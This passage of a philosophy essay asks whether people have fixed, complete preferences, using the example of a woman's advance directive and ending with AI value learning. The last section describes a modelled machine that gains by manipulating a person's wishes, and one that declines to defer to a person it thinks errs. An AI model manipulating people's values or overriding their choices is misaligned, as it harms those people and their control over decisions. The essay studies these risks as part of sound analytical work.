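1. On many questions, nothing about a person before she considers them makes one answer hers.
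2. When she settles such a question, she is not uncovering a hidden ranking.
3. A fixed-values model is true of her only if she has such a ranking.
4. Therefore the model is false of her.

Line 1 is an objection to completeness and determinacy. If nothing about the woman with the advance directive determines how she ranks treatment against comfort care, her values are incomplete, because complete values rank every pair of options. Her values are also indeterminate if they are vague, but they could be determinate if she definitely ranked neither option above the other. Line 2 is an objection to stability and independence of elicitation. Someone who first ranks the options while filling in a form gains a preference she lacked before, and different wording might have led her to a different one. Line 3 connects the failure of these four claims to the model by stating what would have to exist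 for the model to be true.

Lines 1 and 3 are enough for the conclusion. Line 2 would not be enough without line 1, since a form might influence the woman to develop a new preference while an older ranking went unused. But line 2 removes a common reason for believing in the older ranking, which is that people usually reach an answer. If settling a question produces the answer, then reaching one is not evidence that the person had it all along.

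### Whether basic values decide the case

A defender can accept that the woman has never compared these two kinds of care and still reject line 1. Perhaps her basic values are fixed and complete, and she only has to work out how they apply to pneumonia. The economists Stigler and Becker gave the boldest version of this defence in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), where they held that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

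They distinguished the things people buy from the purposes those things serve. On this view, someone who comes to love classical music has not changed her tastes. She always wanted to enjoy music, and she now listens more because years of listening have taught her to get more enjoyment from each hour. Callard's music student would therefore be acquiring a skill, not a value. An addict has a constant taste for euphoria, but each dose of heroin makes future euphoria harder to produce. If he wants nearly as much euphoria however hard it is to get, he will take more and more heroin. People who give up last year's fashions have a constant taste for social distinction, which last year's clothes no longer provide.

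Callahan (2001), in a commentary also called *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, objects that a person who liked chocolate ice cream last year and prefers vanilla this year would ordinarily say her tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker could reply that by "tastes" they mean something more basic. Their main argument for treating tastes as constant was that "no other approach of comparable generality and power is available". The philosopher Richard Bradley answers that the assumptions this requires may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. Heroin and dementia also affect the brain directly, so it would be surprising if either left a person's basic preferences alone and heroin changed only the cost of euphoria.

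But even tastes that never change can be incomplete. Suppose the woman's basic values are continued life and dignity. These values don't determine her choice, which also depends on how much weight she gives each one. The defender could add her family's welfare and her religion, but each would need a weight too. Or he could say that her basic values include an exact set of weights. Those weights would determine her choice, but whether she has them is the point in dispute, so he would need evidence that she does.

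Economists find such evidence in how purchases respond to prices. If heroin doubles in price, the amount addicts then buy shows something about what they will give up for euphoria. The woman pays nothing for either answer, and she has rarely had to trade life against dignity before. Her past might provide a little evidence. Nursing her mother may have taught her to find a life with dementia bearable, which Stigler and Becker could count as a skill. But they would have to estimate how much she learned, and we could always choose a figure that fits whichever box she ticks.

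Question order is a harder problem for the defence. Suppose again that she would tick "comfort care" after a question about dignity and "treat" after one about her grandchildren, with her income, her skills and the medical facts unchanged. The defender can reply that neither answer reflects all her values, but this reply requires that there be one answer she would give with everything in mind. Her basic values could well be steady and still not decide this case. A defender who admits this has accepted line 1 and can defend only a fixed core of values, not a complete set.

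### Describing the options more finely

Suppose the woman gives these two answers. Her preference seems to depend on the preceding question, which suggests that she forms it on the spot. But we could treat the question as part of each option, which would give her four options to rank: treatment and comfort care after a question about dignity, and treatment and comfort care after a question about her grandchildren. Perhaps she has always ranked comfort care above treatment after the dignity question, and treatment above comfort care after the grandchildren question. On this description, her preference never changed, and each form uncovered a different part of it, contrary to line 2.

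Describing options in finer detail is sometimes sensible. A patient may prefer treatment if her daughter has retired and comfort care if her daughter would have to give up a job, without having changed her mind. But we could make any behaviour look like the result of a fixed ranking by adding enough detail to the options.

Suppose she fills in the form ten times and ticks one of the two boxes each time. Her answers can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different records. If she has a fixed preference for one kind of care over the other, only two of these records can occur, because she has to tick the same box every time. If her preference can depend on which of two questions came just before, and each question comes first at least once, four records can occur. If it can also depend on the occasion, then treatment chosen on Monday and treatment chosen on Tuesday are different options, and each option is available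 only once. We can then give a utility of 1 to whatever she picks on each occasion and 0 to the alternative, so all 1,024 records remain possible.

| What distinguishes the options | Possible records under a fixed ranking |
|---|---|
| The kind of care | 2 of 1,024 |
| The kind of care and the preceding question | 4 of 1,024 |
| The kind of care and the occasion | 1,024 of 1,024 |

A ranking that can fit any record of her choices can't predict her next one. When she picks up an eleventh form, both boxes are new options, and we can't infer from her ten earlier answers how she ranks them. The ranking is also an implausible description of her mind. With four kinds of care and ten circumstances that might each be present or absent, she would have to rank 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 options, which form more than eight million pairs. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List similarly object that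 we can preserve fixed preferences in this way only by crediting people with a far more complicated set of attitudes.

Transitivity may also become empty. *Reasons, Rationality and Preferences* (Yasgur 2011) lists this threat among the challenges to theories of preference. In an example of John Broome's, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. These preferences look circular. Maurice can reply that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering and staying at home when he could have gone to Rome are different options, since only the first is cowardly.

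Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might pass this test, but the order of questions on a form does not, because it would be absurd for the woman to care which question came before her antibiotics. If we accept Broome's limit, the defender can no longer turn her two answers into one fixed preference by describing the options more finely. If the defender rejects it, he keeps independence of elicitation in name only, because he has made the way of asking part of what she wants. He also can't advise her doctor, who needs to know whether she prefers treatment to comfort care regardless of which question came first.

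### Utility as a summary of a small problem

An economist who uses a utility function only to summarise choices within a limited problem might accept the first two lines and reject line 3. The function can summarise those choices well even if the person making them has no corresponding ranking in their head.

Savage took a modest view of this kind in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), one of the founding works of decision theory. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". Someone who took "look before you leap" to its extreme would have to choose a single detailed plan for the rest of her life, covering every contingency. Savage thought this ridiculous because nobody could come close to doing it. He added that people could not plan even a picnic this way. They have to isolate what he called a *small world*, a simplified problem that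 leaves out most distinctions. For example, a man choosing between a sedan and a convertible may treat owning each car as a definite outcome, although how much he enjoys it will depend on many things he has ignored.

The woman's choice between treatment at home and treatment in hospital works well as a small world. She places no exact weight on continued life, but a model that uses any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 correctly predicts that she will choose treatment at home. A utility function can therefore be useful even when the person it describes has no complete ranking. If the economist calls the model true only in the sense that it is useful, line 3 is false.

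However, the same function is misleading once we add comfort care to the problem. With a weight of 0.5, for example, it implies that she prefers treatment at home to comfort care, but she has no such preference. We can't tell from the numbers alone that this comparison is less trustworthy than the other. Savage admitted that he could not state general rules for selecting small worlds, and thought it was partly a matter of judgement and experience. Here the economist has to judge which questions she has already settled, so he needs to know something about her values before he can safely summarise her choices.

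Forcing the woman to choose would not close the gaps in her preferences either. Yasgur describes an argument by the economist Michael Mandler that starts with such a choice. If her doctors threatened her with something far worse than either option, she would tick a box, so if preferences are simply choices, hers are complete. But the usual argument for transitivity, the money pump, assumes that people with circular preferences pay for each trade because they judge the new option to be better for them. A tick made under threat need not express that judgement. Mandler concludes that completeness makes sense if preferences are choices, and transitivity if they are judgements of welfare, but that neither interpretation justifies both. A utility function that matches her ranking exactly needs both. Yasgur thinks a different account of preference can justify the two conditions, but with different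 force and only in specified domains.

Whether line 3 is true therefore depends on what someone uses the model for. It is true for a doctor who wants to explain the woman's answer by what she valued beforehand, or to find out whether she answered correctly, but false for an economist who only wants to predict her choices in a problem where the open weights make no difference.

### What could replace the model

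Someone who gives up the complete ranking still needs an account of the values the woman does have. One possibility is that people have a fixed core of values and open questions outside it. This fits Converse's finding that people's party loyalty was far more stable than their opinions on electric power. It fits the woman less well, because her open question comes from a conflict between life and dignity, which are both central to her. We would also need a way to identify the core other than by checking which values stayed the same, since that would make the core fixed by definition.

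A set of admissible rankings, such as those with weights from 0.4 to 0.6, handles conflict between central values better because it leaves the trade-off between them open. Bradley pictures a person with such a set as a group of *avatars* who share her settled attitudes and disagree about everything else. When she makes up her mind, the avatars who disagree with her decision drop out. But this picture does not explain why she decides one way rather than another. It also does not easily account for someone who ends up with a ranking that none of her avatars held, as the music student may after a year of listening.

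Another proposal is that a person's way of revising her values stays fixed. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong suggests studying the procedure by which people update their moral opinions, instead of the final values they might reach. Logicians have worked out procedures of this kind, and Hansson's requires a person to change her preferences as little as possible. Suppose the woman gives life a weight of 0.6 and ranks treatment at home first, treatment in hospital second and comfort care last. She then comes to prefer comfort care to treatment in hospital. Hansson's procedure would have her move comfort care to second place, because that changes only one of her three comparisons, while moving it to first would change two.

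A rule that only counts changes would therefore still rank treatment at home first. But if her preference changed because her weight on life fell to 0.4, comfort care should now be first. Hansson's own version is more flexible and lets preferences about some alternatives change before others, but someone has to specify which ones. To apply the rule correctly, we need to know both her new preference and why it changed.

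A fixed procedure for revising values may also amount to a fixed set of values. If it always produces exactly one set of new values from a person's present values and any course of experience, it already determines her answer to every question under every possible history. This is equivalent to a fixed ranking of options whose descriptions include that history. The argument against fixed values then applies to the procedure too, because she may have no settled view on whether to trust her daughter, her priest or her own first reaction. She might also change how she decides whom to trust, and a further procedure to govern that change would face the same objection. Appealing to the unchanging laws that govern her brain would end the regress, but those laws also govern how she would respond to a stroke or a cult, so few people would call them her values.

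The proposal is more plausible if the procedure is partial. She might always sleep on an important decision and talk it over with her daughter, but this need not lead to one particular answer, just as the fixed rules of chess don't determine who wins. Her doctor could combine this procedure with a set of rankings by acting on what all the rankings agree on and giving her time and company to settle the rest in her usual way.

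### Machines that infer what people value

Researchers who want machines to learn what people value face the same choice of models. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a machine observes what a person does and infers a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person wants to take that action.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine this function. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The machine observes only the behaviour, π, and every pair for which *p*(*R*) = π fits it perfectly. Every reward function belongs to at least one such pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward function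 is. If the woman ticks "comfort care", she may want comfort care and choose sensibly, she may want treatment and always choose the opposite of what she wants, or she may tick that box regardless of what she wants. A machine could not tell these cases apart even if it knew what she would do in every possible situation.

The machine cannot work out what she wants by choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour, as Occam's razor recommends. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. In any reasonable programming language, a few extra lines turn a description of her behaviour into an absurd explanation of it. One such explanation gives a reward of 1 to every action she takes and 0 to every other, and assumes that she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The same trick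 fitted all 1,024 records of the ten forms. Reversing both her wishes and her planner also adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity does not even distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

A believable explanation would have to include many details, such as how much an arbitrary number raises the price people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. The researchers prove that the absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible. They argue that believable ones are longer, but present this as a conjecture.

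Knowing how someone reached a decision could help us infer what they want. In the paper's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls instead of folding. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confident play that his hand is better than hers. If we could interpret her thinking well enough to see whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, we would know which motive she had.

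People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. The researchers infer that people share *normative assumptions* about which wishes are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that people cannot have learned these assumptions from observation alone. The proof would apply equally to a woman with a complete ranking, so it does not show that people lack fixed values. It still matters to both sides of the argument, because without such assumptions no record of choices could establish a hidden ranking or rule one out. The case for line 2 relies on the normative assumption that a student's social security number is no reason to pay more for a keyboard.

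Armstrong has also argued that many human values are underdetermined and therefore easy to manipulate. If an earlier question can change people's minds about admitting communist reporters, a machine that controls the questions can change the values it is supposed to serve. But a machine that ignored every answer influenced this way would have little evidence to use where people's values are unsettled. He thinks that making human values fully precise also requires value judgements. For example, whether drunken behaviour reveals people's true values depends partly on whether those deciding, who will probably be sober, want it to.

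The paper with Mindermann models how a machine could gain by changing someone's wishes. Suppose leaving a person alone is worth 50 by her present wishes. The machine could instead make her want something very easy to supply, and the result would be worth 1,000 by her new wishes and 45 by her old ones. If it assigns even a 1 per cent chance to the new wishes being the right standard for the changed person, the expected value of changing her is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 45 = 54.55. This is more than 50, so the machine will change her. A designer could try to prevent this by making the machine judge every result by her old wishes, but that standard would not count the change as a loss on questions those wishes leave open.

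One way to avoid filling such gaps for people is to let them report the gaps. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that people comparing a language model's answers usually have to pick one, even when they find them incomparable. In their model, a person has two utility functions, and when forced to choose, she combines them using a weight that varies slightly each time.

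Suppose the weight the woman gives to life averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Treatment at home scores higher than comfort care whenever the weight is above 0.45, so she will choose it in about 84 per cent of forced choices. A machine that assumes she has a single utility function will interpret the other 16 per cent as errors. If it is certain that treatment at home is worth 5.9 to her and comfort care 5.5, it calculates an expected value of 5.9 from deciding for her and only about 5.84 (0.84 × 5.9 + 0.16 × 5.5) from letting her decide, so it will not consult her.

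Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a machine never does best by deferring to a person who seems to make errors. If she can answer "incomparable", the machine can learn both of her utility functions. They prove that in that case no other option dominates deferring to her, as long as she makes no real errors.

The problem with forced choices depends largely on the machine's certainty. A machine that is unsure of a person's utilities may defer to her even if she seems to make errors. In 1,000 simulations with a single utility function, the version that used only its best estimate never deferred, while versions that also represented their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues therefore claim more than they prove when they call the usual method "flawed from the start". They also acknowledge that their guarantees can fail if the person and the machine have different beliefs about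 the world.

People would probably answer "incomparable" for several reasons. Some would be torn between two things they care about, while others would be tired or have no opinion, which may have been true of many of the annotators Ghafouri and colleagues studied. The model covers only people torn between definite utilities. If the woman's idea of dignity is vague, she may have no definite second utility function for a machine to learn. Her doctor or the developers of a language model could ask why she could not choose, which would help to separate these cases.
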